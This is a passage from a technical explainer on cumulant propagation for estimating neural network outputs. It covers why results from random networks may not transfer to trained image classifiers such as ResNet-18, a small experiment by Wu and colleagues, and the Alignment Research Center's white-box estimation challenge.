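These results do not carry over directly to image classifiers. When weights are random and independent, the values in a wide layer are close to Gaussian, so a few cumulants describe them well. Training makes the weights depend on one another. The Alignment Research Center expects that particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can then matter much more, and that the method would need a way to find which ones to track.

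A small experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this. They trained a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network, using cumulant propagation to estimate the training loss. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar number of FLOPs. They suggest that the estimates may get worse once the weights are no longer random. Another possible reason is that the random errors in ordinary training partly cancel across steps, while a bias in the estimates can build up.

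The task also differs from estimating stability. Each input value had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, whereas stability concerns much weaker noise around a particular image. A ResNet-18 has convolutions, shortcuts and more layers than any network in these tests, which had at most 12 hidden layers. An accurate average for each output would also not be enough to calculate p. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that current methods break down as random networks get deeper, and that good estimates for trained networks are a challenge "even for tiny models".
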